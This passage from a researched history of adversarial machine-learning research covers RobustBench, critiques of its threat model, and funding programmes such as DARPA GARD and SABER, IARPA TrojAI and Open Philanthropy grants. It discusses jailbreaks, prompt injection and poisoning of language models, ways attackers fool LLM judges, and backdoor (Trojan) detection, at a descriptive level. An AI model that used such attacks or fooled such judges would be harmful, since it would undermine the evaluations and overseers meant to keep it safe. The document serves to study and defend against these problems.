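In all three cases the modified model ended up slightly below the one it was meant to improve. The CIFAR-10 drop was about two points, but others have been larger. The score of a NeurIPS 2021 entry whose design borrows from differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attackers used adversarial examples made on a related model. An ICLR 2020 entry's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack is therefore reliable for most of the defences that the benchmark admits, but some prove less robust when attacked individually.

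The ranking also depends on which score is used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) sorts models by AutoAttack score and so ranks the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second, at 73.10%.

### When the leaderboard was last updated

An early copy of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed about 45 defended CIFAR-10 models at the end of 2020. On 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed 98, the newest from papers published in 2024. Bunzel also counted 98 in July 2026, with none later than 2024.

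The ranking is undated, but according to Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers created its code repository on 19 June 2020, last changed it on 31 March 2025, and published a packaged release on 11 April 2025. In late February 2026, *robustbench by RobustBench*, a page on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, still listed the last change as eleven months old. The maintainers therefore probably added the last new models between late 2024 and spring 2025, after the ranking had been active for about four and a half years.

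Waseda's list added about 2,800 papers in the year to August 2026, but few if any led to a new entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. One possible reason is that beating the best scores now takes hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures and a great deal of computing power. Another is that researchers had turned to language models, which RobustBench does not test. AutoAttack is still commonly used, and Bunzel calls it widely accepted.

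### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards with undefended ones. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the main ranking average 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images, about 12 points below the best undefended model's 99.50%. For the ten most robust models, the gap is 5.85 points. The average gap is 29 points on CIFAR-100 and 18 on ImageNet.

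The best undefended models are a demanding comparison because they often have better designs than the networks used in robustness research. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average CIFAR-10 gap shrank to 7.6 points, though about half of all the matches were approximate. Defended models have been catching up over the years, but in the most recent year they were still more than six points behind on CIFAR-10. Bunzel argues that papers should routinely report this gap, because a company considering a defence cannot otherwise tell whether 84% accuracy means giving up two points or ten.

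### Are small pixel changes the right test?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. Goodfellow, who had helped start research on adversarial examples four years earlier, was a co-author. They objected that real attackers rarely have to limit themselves to tiny changes to a given picture. A person who wants to get a banned image past a filter can crop it, add a border or take a new photograph. A model may therefore have high robust accuracy at 8/255 and still be easy to fool in other ways.

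Practitioners seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022), which presents a simulated contest between attackers and defenders, attributed the low interest in adversarial examples outside research to an unmotivating threat model and a lack of suitable tools. It cited a survey in which most organizations had heard of adversarial examples but found the subject "futuristic".

Croce and colleagues acknowledge the criticism, describing resistance to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They chose it mainly because it was the most studied kind. The perturbation budgets were small enough that the correct label stayed the same, which avoided disputes about what counts as a mistake. The benchmark's documentation also describes benefits outside security, citing studies that found adversarially trained models can be easier to interpret and can adapt better to new tasks.

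Their argument that a model must resist tiny changes holds only for attackers who control every pixel that reaches it. Someone who sticks a label on a road sign does not have that control, and a defence could be useful against that person without scoring well on RobustBench. But a common test needs a rule that everyone can apply in the same way, and nobody has agreed on how large a sticker or a change in camera angle to allow.

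The evidence on whether this kind of robustness carries over to other image changes is mixed. In a test in the RobustBench documentation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the common corruptions. On the CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard, a model trained to resist L∞ perturbations scores 82.82%, against 73.46% for the undefended model.

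AutoAttack also has critics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compared many properties of image classifiers, used simpler attacks because AutoAttack reduced nearly every undefended model to under 10% accuracy, too low to distinguish between them. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Lorenz and colleagues, which found that AutoAttack changes images enough for a detector to spot them easily, and that the results depend on image resolution. The first objection matters little for RobustBench, which ranks models trained to resist attack. Detection is more relevant, because an attacker whose images are easily detected may fail in practice even when the classifier is wrong.

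### Testing language models

In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that the shift to language models has made progress harder to achieve and measure. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026 as "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They consider even the image problem largely unsolved after a decade, although it had a clear goal, a fixed budget and a simple score, and they warn that another ten years of work may achieve little.

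Much of their argument is that language models lack the things that made a benchmark like RobustBench possible:

- **A definition of failure.** An image classifier's label is right or wrong. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful depends on context and opinion, and even people who are not experts in the subject struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work.
- **A limit on the attacker.** Besides setting no perturbation budget, some researchers let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. Without a limit, even a request to repeat a harmful sentence could count as a successful attack.
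- **A strong automatic attack.** Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, which gives an attack a slope to follow, but words cannot. According to Rando and colleagues, people working by hand still found better attacks on language models than software did. A defender therefore has no equivalent of AutoAttack to run.
- **A fixed model.** Companies update their chatbots without announcing it, so a second group may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

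Researchers commonly deal with the first problem by asking another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues list several weaknesses of this method. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to an attacker. Attackers can fool the judge. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers. Researchers also have to check that the defended model is still useful, since a chatbot that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score.

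The paper is a position paper based on case studies and does not measure progress directly. Some of its pessimism is questionable, because image scores improved substantially once researchers had a reliable test. But they improved under the best conditions the field has had, and the leading model still fails on about a quarter of very small pictures with only ten possible labels. The same approach seems unlikely to work faster on a problem with no agreed budget or score.

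Research on language models avoids one fault that Gilmer and colleagues found in the earlier work on images, which put unrealistic limits on the attacker. A person trying to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot really can type anything, so it is realistic to assume an attacker without a perturbation budget. But this makes robustness harder to measure, because nobody can search all possible texts or even agree on how to sample them. The image researchers' threat model made robustness easy to measure but rarely matched real attacks.

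The difficulties are more severe in some research areas than in others. Rando and colleagues checked six areas against seven obstacles to defining, solving and evaluating a problem. Poisoning faces all seven, while jailbreaks and prompt injection face six each. Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular item was in a model's training data, faces only three.

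## The DARPA GARD program

In February 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited researchers to compete for funding to build better defences. Carlini and his collaborators released their guidelines for testing defences the same month. DARPA is part of the Department of Defense and pays universities and companies to do ambitious research. Its programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), funded work on adversarial robustness from 2020 to 2024.

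### What counts as a dedicated programme

In a dedicated funding program, the funder chooses a subject, sets aside a budget for it, invites proposals, and pays several teams to work on it for a fixed period. With an ordinary grant, a researcher proposes the subject, and the funder weighs the proposal against others that may be unrelated. A program therefore shows that the funder wanted a group of people to take up the subject, not just that it was willing to support one project.

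By this definition, the support that Barreno and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 does not count, because there is no sign that either agency had set money aside for the security of learning systems. The Army Research Office's support for the 2017 Palo Alto workshop does not count either, since it went to a one-day meeting. DARPA's Young Faculty Award is a harder case because it is a programme. In its March 2019 budget book, DARPA planned $17 million a year for the award, which gives junior academics two-year grants in fifteen topic areas, including machine learning and the spread of infectious diseases. But its purpose is to interest young researchers in defence problems, so a robustness project it funded would still be a single grant.

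GARD meets every part of the definition, but its starting date depends on which event one chooses:

| Event | Date | Lag from December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA announces the programme in a special notice | 24 January 2019 | 5 years 1 month |
| DARPA invites full proposals | 12 February 2019 | 5 years 2 months |
| The University of Southern California's award begins | 30 January 2020 | 6 years 1 month |

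The best date for the GARD program is 12 February 2019, because DARPA set out its subject, rules and application deadlines that day. This was 14 months after the first dedicated workshop with an open call and 20 months before the release of RobustBench.

### How DARPA saw the field in 2019

DARPA's launch announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), used the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Hava Siegelmann, the programme's first manager, said that people had "rushed ahead" with machine learning while paying little attention to its vulnerabilities.

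DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, described a "rapidly proliferating" field in which attacks were becoming more complex, needed less and less knowledge of the target, and kept beating new defences. It also called the field "increasingly pessimistic", because researchers were starting to suspect that good defences might be much harder to develop than new attacks. Some recent theory suggested that attacks on deep networks were inevitable. DARPA had already used the phrase about pessimism in its January notice, which was quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

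The evidence supports both descriptions. Adversa AI counted nearly three times as many papers in 2018 as in 2017, and that same year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the defences they examined.

DARPA was less accurate about the field's age and size. It called adversarial AI a new field arising from very recent advances in machine learning, a belief Biggio and Roli had tried to correct two years earlier. It also wrote that researchers had proposed "dozens" of attacks and defences, although Adversa AI counted more than 900 papers by the end of 2018.

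DARPA singled out adversarial training as promising because it is designed to work against any attack within the perturbation budget. But it was slow, and it did not protect against attacks whose size was measured differently. For example, a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail against large changes to a few pixels. DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad categories of attack. Siegelmann compared them to the immune system, which fights off an infection and remembers it.

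### What DARPA asked for

DARPA planned a 48-month programme and divided the work into technical areas:

- **Theory (TA1.1).** Teams would look for the causes of vulnerability, develop new measures of robustness, and work out how well a defence could perform given the resources of both sides.
- **Defences (TA1.2).** DARPA called this the heart of the programme. Teams had to defend models that work with still images and at least one of audio and video. They also had to go beyond classification to tasks such as finding an object in a scene or predicting what will happen next.
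- **Evaluation (TA2).** One team would build a testbed, software that runs defences against published attacks under set conditions.

DARPA expected to make several awards for theory and defences but only one for evaluation. It barred the evaluation team from the other work to keep the tests objective, and a separate government evaluator would design the test scenarios. A year later, Carlini argued that researchers gain nothing by breaking their own defences, a problem GARD had addressed by assigning the testing to a different team.

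The tests were to become harder with each phase:

| Phase | Length | Sensors | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | one, such as a single camera | large image collections, on the scale of ImageNet or bigger |
| 2 | 18 months | several of the same kind, such as multiple cameras | black-box attacks, combined attacks, backdoors |
| 3 | 18 months | different kinds together, such as audio and video | white-box attacks, defences that adapt or collect more data |

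At least one scenario in each phase would take place in the physical world. A defence that only checks or cleans up image files may not detect stickers on a street sign, because the photograph of the sign is genuine. DARPA also criticised researchers for assuming that attackers had unlimited computing power, and required teams to measure the time and resources their methods used.

The planned order of attacks was also unusual. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker from the start, whereas DARPA planned to add black-box attacks in Phase 2 and white-box attacks in Phase 3. Teams could therefore begin with easier problems, but a defence could also do well in the first year without facing the attacks that had broken many published defences.

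### What DARPA left out

GARD covered attacks on a trained model's inputs and attacks on its training data, so it was broader than adversarial robustness in the narrow sense. It excluded stealing data and reconstructing it from a model, which are also part of adversarial machine learning. DARPA described GARD as basic research and also ruled out ordinary cybersecurity, general game theory, and work on military systems or data.

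DARPA excluded work on robustness to random noise because attackers can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. It also excluded methods that only detected attacks, although detection could be part of a larger defence.

DARPA's most questionable restriction was that teams should not invent new attacks. It said the programme would rely "exclusively on published attacks" to develop and evaluate its defences. The evaluation team would add attacks as other researchers published them and adapt them to the test scenarios, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one.

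But nobody can publish an adaptive attack before the defence it targets exists, and such attacks exposed the weak defences in 2018 and 2020. A GARD team whose defence merely made gradients unreliable could therefore have scored well on every published attack. The rule makes sense for a programme about defence, because it kept teams from spending the money on more attacks. How much it weakened the tests depends on how freely the evaluators interpreted the word "adapt".

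### How GARD measured a defence

DARPA's two main measures use four accuracy figures, each the share of test inputs that a system gets right:

- **N** is the accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- **P** is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- **B** is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, the baseline. DARPA gave Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training as an example.
- **M** is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

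The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) are:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM and DIBD both start from M − P, the accuracy that the new defence recovers. DFOM divides this by the accuracy lost to the attack, so it is 0 if the defence recovers nothing and 1 if it recovers everything. DIBD divides it by the accuracy that the baseline defence recovers, so a value above 1 means that the new defence outperforms the baseline.

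Suppose that a model classifies 90% of pictures correctly, an attack cuts this to 10%, adversarial training brings it back to 40%, and a new defence brings it back to 50%. Then N = 0.90, P = 0.10, B = 0.40 and M = 0.50, which gives:

DFOM = (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50

DIBD = (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.40 / 0.30 ≈ 1.33

The new defence undoes half the damage and wins back a third more accuracy than adversarial training does. DARPA set these targets:

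| Type of data | Phase 1 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 2 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 3 (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The example passes both Phase 1 targets for images, though only just in the case of DIBD. With the same N, P and B, the later targets would require these accuracies under attack:

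| Phase | M needed for the DFOM target | M needed for the DIBD target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.34 | above 0.49 |
| 2 | above 0.66 | above 0.70 |
| 3 | above 0.86 | above 1.00 |

The Phase 3 target for DIBD is impossible here because it would require an accuracy above 100%. Even a perfect defence, with M = N = 0.90, gets a DIBD of only 0.80 / 0.30 ≈ 2.67. The Phase 1 target for DFOM is too easy, since it requires an accuracy above 34% and adversarial training already reaches 40%.

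DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's. In the example, the baseline has a DFOM of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. A defence that repairs all the damage has a DFOM of 1, so its DIBD is 1 / 0.375 ≈ 2.67. To reach a DIBD of 3, the baseline must repair less than a third of the damage, unless the defended model does better under attack than the undefended model does without an attack. For the sound and video targets of 100, the baseline must repair less than 1%. DARPA noted that there was far less research on audio than on images, so it may have expected existing defences for sound and video to be nearly useless.

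The image targets would be demanding on CIFAR-10, a familiar test. RobustBench's scores for an undefended network and for Mądry and colleagues' network, used as the baseline, give N = 0.95, P = 0 and B = 0.44, so the highest possible DIBD is about 2.2. The best network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, five years after DARPA set the targets. It scores 73.71%, which gives a DFOM of about 0.78 and a DIBD of about 1.7. That would meet the Phase 2 target for DFOM but not the one for DIBD. GARD's scenarios used different data and attacks, so this comparison doesn't show how its teams did.

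Both measures are needed because DIBD can be very high for a poor defence if the baseline barely works. With N = 0.90, P = 0.10, B = 0.11 and M = 0.20, DIBD is 10, but the model is wrong on 80% of inputs and DFOM is only 0.125. Neither measure includes the defended model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, so a defence could score well while making the model noticeably less accurate on them. Bunzel later measured this loss of accuracy on RobustBench's models. DARPA did plan to examine other drawbacks, including computing time, energy use and the errors of any attack detector.

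DARPA's rule for meeting the targets was also ambiguous. The agency expected results to vary between random samples of inputs and wanted to see them as a histogram. It required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. This could mean that 90% of the samples had to meet the target, or that only the best 10% did, which would be much easier.

### Teams and awards

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams, with Intel as the main contractor. Intel called the work a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" project. I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) dates the announcement to 10 April 2020. In the first phase, the team tried to improve object detection in images and videos by using coherence in space, time and meaning. The objects a model detects should fit together within a picture and from one frame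 to the next. If an attacker changes one detection, it may no longer fit with the others.

Intel, a contractor on the programme, also conceded that adversarial attacks were "rare". Gilmer and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that much of the research lacked a realistic security problem. Intel did the work because it expected cars and other machines to depend increasingly on these models.

The University of Southern California's award is better documented. According to HigherGov's *HR00112020009*, a copy of the federal award record, the university applied on 11 April 2019, the last day for proposals, with a project called Learning Robust Representations. DARPA first committed $880,000 for 12 months, the length of Phase 1. It later extended the work to 16 May 2024 and raised the total to $4,859,695, or about $1.1 million a year. This pattern fits the staged funding that DARPA had reserved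 the right to use, with options to continue at the end of a phase.

DARPA awarded the University of Maryland $3.1 million, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, published by the university's institute for computer studies, UMIACS. The researchers wanted defences that were mathematically proven to stop certain attacks. They planned to protect systems such as copyright filters and detectors of terrorist material, which are closer to the spam and malware filters of the early research than to self-driving cars.

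IBM, the non-profit research organization MITRE, Two Six Technologies, Google Research and the University of Chicago worked on GARD's tools. It is less certain who else took part. The Open Source Initiative interviewed Bruce Draper, who managed GARD after Siegelmann, and the interview's web page links to 14 universities, companies and research organizations. Seven appear in the sources above. The others are Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, MIT, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, the University of Central Florida, the University of Wisconsin and Embedded Intelligence. They may all have been GARD teams, but the page does not describe them that way, and it also links to subjects that came up in the conversation, such as ChatGPT.

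### What it cost

DARPA had not fixed the size of the awards when it invited proposals. Its budget books give some idea of the scale:

| US fiscal year | GARD budget | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.1 million | planned for the current year |
| 2020 | $17.244 million | requested |
| 2024 | $10 million | requested |
| 2025 | nothing | requested |

The 2019 money was for the US government's fiscal year that ended in September 2019, before the research teams began work. DARPA's stated plan for that year was to identify causes of vulnerability and develop ways to measure robustness. The larger sum for 2020 was to pay for defences and the first version of the testbed.

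The first three figures add up to $33.3 million. If DARPA spent between $10 million and $17 million in each of the three years from 2021 to 2023, the total would be between about $63 million and $85 million. This estimate is rough because budget requests can differ from spending, and the figures for the middle years could fall outside the assumed annual range.

GARD was the largest of three new AI programmes in the same part of DARPA's 2020 budget. DARPA requested $16.8 million for Machine Common Sense, which aimed to give machines everyday reasoning, and $14.5 million for Learning with Less Labels, which aimed to reduce the labelled data that models need. But robustness was a small part of DARPA's spending on AI, which exceeded $2 billion from 2018 to early 2024 under a campaign called AI Next.

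The programme's effect on the number of papers is hard to see. By the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, American output on the subject fell slightly between 2019 and 2024, although GARD was paying American teams for most of that time. Output might have fallen further without the programme, and DARPA wanted software and tests as well as papers. The field had grown very quickly before the funding began, so GARD cannot have caused that growth.

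### Armory and the public release of the tools

On 21 December 2021, midway through the programme, DARPA released several of GARD's tools to the public. Draper compared this with cryptography, where researchers make systems stronger by letting everybody try to break them. DARPA (2021) described four main items:

- **Armory** is the testbed. It runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, and researchers can alter the scenarios to see whether the defence still works.
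- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a Python library of attacks and defences that Armory uses. IBM had started it outside GARD, and the programme added datasets and methods of evaluation.
- **APRICOT** is a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches, printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene to confuse the model.
- **The Google Research Self-Study repository** is a collection of defences that Google's researchers knew to be broken. Each uses a common idea, and anyone learning to test defences can practise by finding out why it fails.

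In 2020, Carlini and his colleagues had found that researchers wrote about the known mistakes and then made them anyway. The self-study collection addressed this weakness, since someone who has taken apart a few broken defences may be better at noticing the same faults in their own. The collection could also partly make up for GARD's ban on inventing attacks, because it taught teams how to test a defence more thoroughly than a fixed list of attacks would.

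DARPA justified the release by writing that there were few methods for testing defences and that the existing ones lacked "rigor and sophistication". This was somewhat unfair by late 2021, since RobustBench had been testing defences with a strong standard attack for over a year. But RobustBench only tests small changes to still images. Armory was meant to cover audio, video and the situations that Gilmer and colleagues had accused researchers of ignoring, such as a patch on a real object.

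The tools reached people outside the research teams. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, listed them in *GARD* (2022). Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD had taken IBM's toolbox and "made it better". But a later version of Armory seems to have attracted little interest. An undated entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms shows that 18 people had bookmarked its code, five had copied it, and the developers had last changed it eight months earlier. These numbers leave out anyone who used the original version or only ART, so they are a poor measure of the overall influence of GARD's tools.

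### How GARD ended

DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024 and pass its results to other parts of the Defense Department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that the agency had given some of the program's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the CDAO could adapt the tools for military use and share them across the department.

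Turek also said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise patterns. His remarks, as DefenseScoop reported them, included no scores. DARPA's official page on the programme, *GARD*, describes the tools and names the organizations behind them, but gives no DFOM or DIBD results. Without those, Turek's statement is hard to assess. The best available defence can still fall far short of a target, and in cases like the worked example, even a perfect defence could not meet it.

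Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop still described existing defences as "brittle" and attributed this to researchers' focus on individual attacks and poor testing. DARPA had given almost the same reasons for starting GARD in 2019. This is weak evidence that GARD failed, since agencies often reuse programme descriptions from year to year, but it does not suggest that DARPA thought the problem was solved.

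### From defence to attack with SABER

On 12 March 2025, about ten months after the Southern California award ended, DARPA invited proposals for a very different programme. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA sought people for a red team that would attack AI-dependent military vehicles and drones to find their weaknesses. Air & Space Forces Magazine had mentioned a related programme, more specific to the military, in its report on GARD's tools. SABER fits that description, although the magazine may have meant something else.

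DARPA planned two nine-month exercises of four experiments each. In one, the red team would try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it would try to make helicopter-style drones fail in reconnaissance or attack missions. The first experiment in each exercise would use only existing methods, as a baseline for judging new ones. DARPA would score the red team on the performance, cost and speed of its attacks.

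DARPA justified SABER by arguing that most earlier studies had let the attacker change the model's input perfectly and see its weights, without asking how anyone would get that access in practice. A patch that works in a laboratory may fail outdoors because of glare, bad weather or the angle of the camera. DARPA therefore regarded the published results as an upper limit on the damage attacks could do, and wanted to know how much would occur in real conditions. SABER's red team receives no passwords or model weights in advance and has to find its own way into the system, for example by hacking a sensor.

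GARD had already tried to deal with part of this problem by including physical tests in every phase. SABER goes further by attacking whole machines, but its purpose is different. The agency's answers to applicants, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), state that the programme is "not interested in defense", although the red team will tell the owners of the systems what it finds. The two programmes also differ in what they allow researchers to do:

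| | GARD (2019) | SABER (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | general defences | attacks on particular military systems |
| New attacks | out of scope | the main product |
| Military systems | out of scope | the target |
| Type of research | basic research | non-fundamental research |
| Results | published papers and public tools | DARPA reviews any publication first |

SABER also left out language models, which many robustness researchers had moved on to by 2025. The program focused on models that interpret sensor data, because DARPA expected the military to use those widely in the near future. Experience with attacking chatbots could still help an applicant.

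SABER meets the definition of a dedicated programme used for GARD, since it has a named subject, an open call and several planned awards. It is weaker evidence of an organized academic field because participants in its exercises need a security clearance of "secret" or above, and university researchers cannot publish their SABER work without DARPA's approval. GARD's teams, by contrast, had to produce papers and share code that anyone could later try to break.

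## Other funders, and the people who worked in the field

When DARPA invited proposals for GARD in February 2019, another US agency was already paying for research on attacks against learning systems. A subject counts as funded if someone gives money for it by name, in a call for proposals or in a grant's title or stated purpose. It counts as staffed if it is some people's main paid work. Work on adversarial examples does not count toward either if a professor does it with part of a general machine-learning grant, or if someone writes one paper on the subject and moves on.

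Wieland Brendel leads a group for robust machine learning in Tübingen, according to the biography published with *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. His position comes from the Emmy Noether programme, a German scheme for early-career researchers in all fields, so it is evidence that the subject had dedicated staff but not dedicated funding.

### The National Science Foundation

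The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started several three-year grants on the security of learning systems in August 2018. One, at MIT, began on 15 August, according to CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a project record on a research community's website. CPS-VO's *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network Based AI* describes another, at Columbia University, for testing and debugging deep networks. New York University and Columbia won a grant to defend networks against backdoors. NYU Tandon's *Seeking a New Element in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates the danger with a stop sign outside the researchers' office, which a backdoored model read as a speed limit sign after they stuck a Post-it note on it.

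The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) was much larger. Penn State, which led the center, shared the award with five other universities and put the total at $9.98 million over five years. According to Price (2018), *National Science Foundation (NSF) Awards $78.2 Million (225+ New Projects)*, NSF announced on 24 October 2018 that it was giving $78.2 million to more than 225 projects on cybersecurity and privacy. CTML received about an eighth of that money.

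Patrick McDaniel of Penn State led the center with six colleagues: Dan Boneh and Percy Liang of Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri of San Diego, David Evans of Virginia, Somesh Jha of Wisconsin and Dawn Song of Berkeley. At least five of the seven had organized one of the two dedicated workshops in late 2017, so NSF was supporting people who already worked together.

Only part of the work of the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) concerned adversarial examples. NSF divided the research into three directions: defending trained models from adversarial inputs, protecting training data, and dealing with the misuse of advanced models, including fake content and model theft. If the money was split equally, the first direction got about $3.3 million. NSF also wanted the center to build a long-term research community through an online course, a summer school and an annual conference. In a later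 summary slide, the center claimed more than 50 publications and 65 keynotes and distinguished lectures.

According to Penn State's *Professor leads national workshop, authors cybersecurity report for White House*, the White House asked McDaniel to lead a 2019 workshop on AI and cybersecurity largely because of the grant he led. The workshop's report advised the government on where to spend research money.

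CTML does not meet the strict definition of a dedicated programme, because its researchers proposed the subject themselves in NSF's general cybersecurity competition. GARD therefore remains the first dedicated programme. But the marker for paid programmes and posts only requires money explicitly intended for the subject, and the August 2018 grants meet that condition. This puts the marker at 4 years and 8 months after December 2013, six months before GARD's call.

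### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its TrojAI programme dealt with backdoors, which IARPA called Trojans. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued on 2 May in partnership with IARPA, asked for software that inspects a finished network and estimates the probability that it contains a Trojan.

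In the first stage, the software would have 24 hours to examine 100 hidden networks, half of them with Trojans. Its score on each network is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores −ln(0.5), or about 0.693, and a perfect detector scores 0. IARPA set the target halfway between those scores, at 0.347. A detector would reach that by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71% every time.

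Adversarial examples were "not the object of interest", but IARPA expected them to interfere with Trojan detection. Even a network that nobody has tampered with may misjudge almost any picture when a certain pattern is added, and a detector could mistake that pattern for a Trojan. To reduce these false alarms, IARPA planned to train the test networks with published defences against adversarial examples where possible. Like DARPA in GARD, it barred its teams from inventing new attacks.

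TrojAI's call for proposals was unusual in stating how many people the money should support. The Army Research Office expected to pay for 8 to 10 lead researchers at 20% of their time and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year, or about 18 to 22 full-time posts. The teams were to cooperate rather than compete, with weekly calls, a shared chat workspace and a two-day workshop every six months, one a year alongside a major machine-learning conference. IARPA was therefore paying for the regular contact that Mullins regarded as the second stage in the development of a specialty.

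IARPA planned for its TrojAI programme to last two years, but it ran about three times as long. In October 2022, Boston University announced in *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022) that it had been selected for the second phase, alongside SRI International and Stony Brook University. In May 2025, Peraton, one of the contractors, described the work as nearing completion in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* (2025). By then IARPA had extended the programme from image classifiers to models for language, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning.

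The test networks and the leaderboard were open to researchers outside the programme, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. The programme's manager told AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, that much of its data seemed to have become a standard for research on poisoning. He had an interest in saying so, but he cited researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London who were not part of TrojAI and had used the data to build a kind of firewall for models.

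### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded adversarial robustness research for a different reason than the security agencies. It described most of these grants as "a means to improve AI safety" and placed them under its work on risks from advanced AI. It was concerned that a powerful system might fail badly on unusual inputs, whether or not a criminal had designed them.

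Most of the money came as three-year grants to individual professors. Several went to researchers at an earlier stage, including Cihang Xie (Open Philanthropy, *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research*) and Robin Jia (Good Ventures, *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, 2021). Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Shibani Santurkar's award dates from the same month as Jia's (Longterm Wiki, *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*).

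| University | Researcher | Amount | Record, with date where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen | Matthias Bethge | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
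| Stanford | Shibani Santurkar | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki, August 2021 |
| Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley | Dawn Song | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Good Ventures, August 2021 |
| Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy, January 2021 |
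| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy, January 2023 |
| Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy, August 2021 |

These 14 grants total about $5.7 million, and just over half went to MIT and Tübingen. Several recipients had worked on how to test defences. Hein had co-written AutoAttack, the attack that RobustBench uses. Brendel and Mądry had worked with Carlini to break thirteen published defences, and Wagner had helped to break an earlier set in 2018. Open Philanthropy also reimbursed Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt and two colleagues $2,351 for computing and other technology costs in a study of robustness to kinds of attack that a model's designers had not foreseen.

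### ELSA

European money came later and covered more subjects. ELLIS, a network of European machine-learning researchers, announced the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) in *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (August 2022). ELSA began with 26 universities, institutes and companies. The European Union contributed about €7.5 million and the United Kingdom and Switzerland another €2.5 million, for an initial three years.

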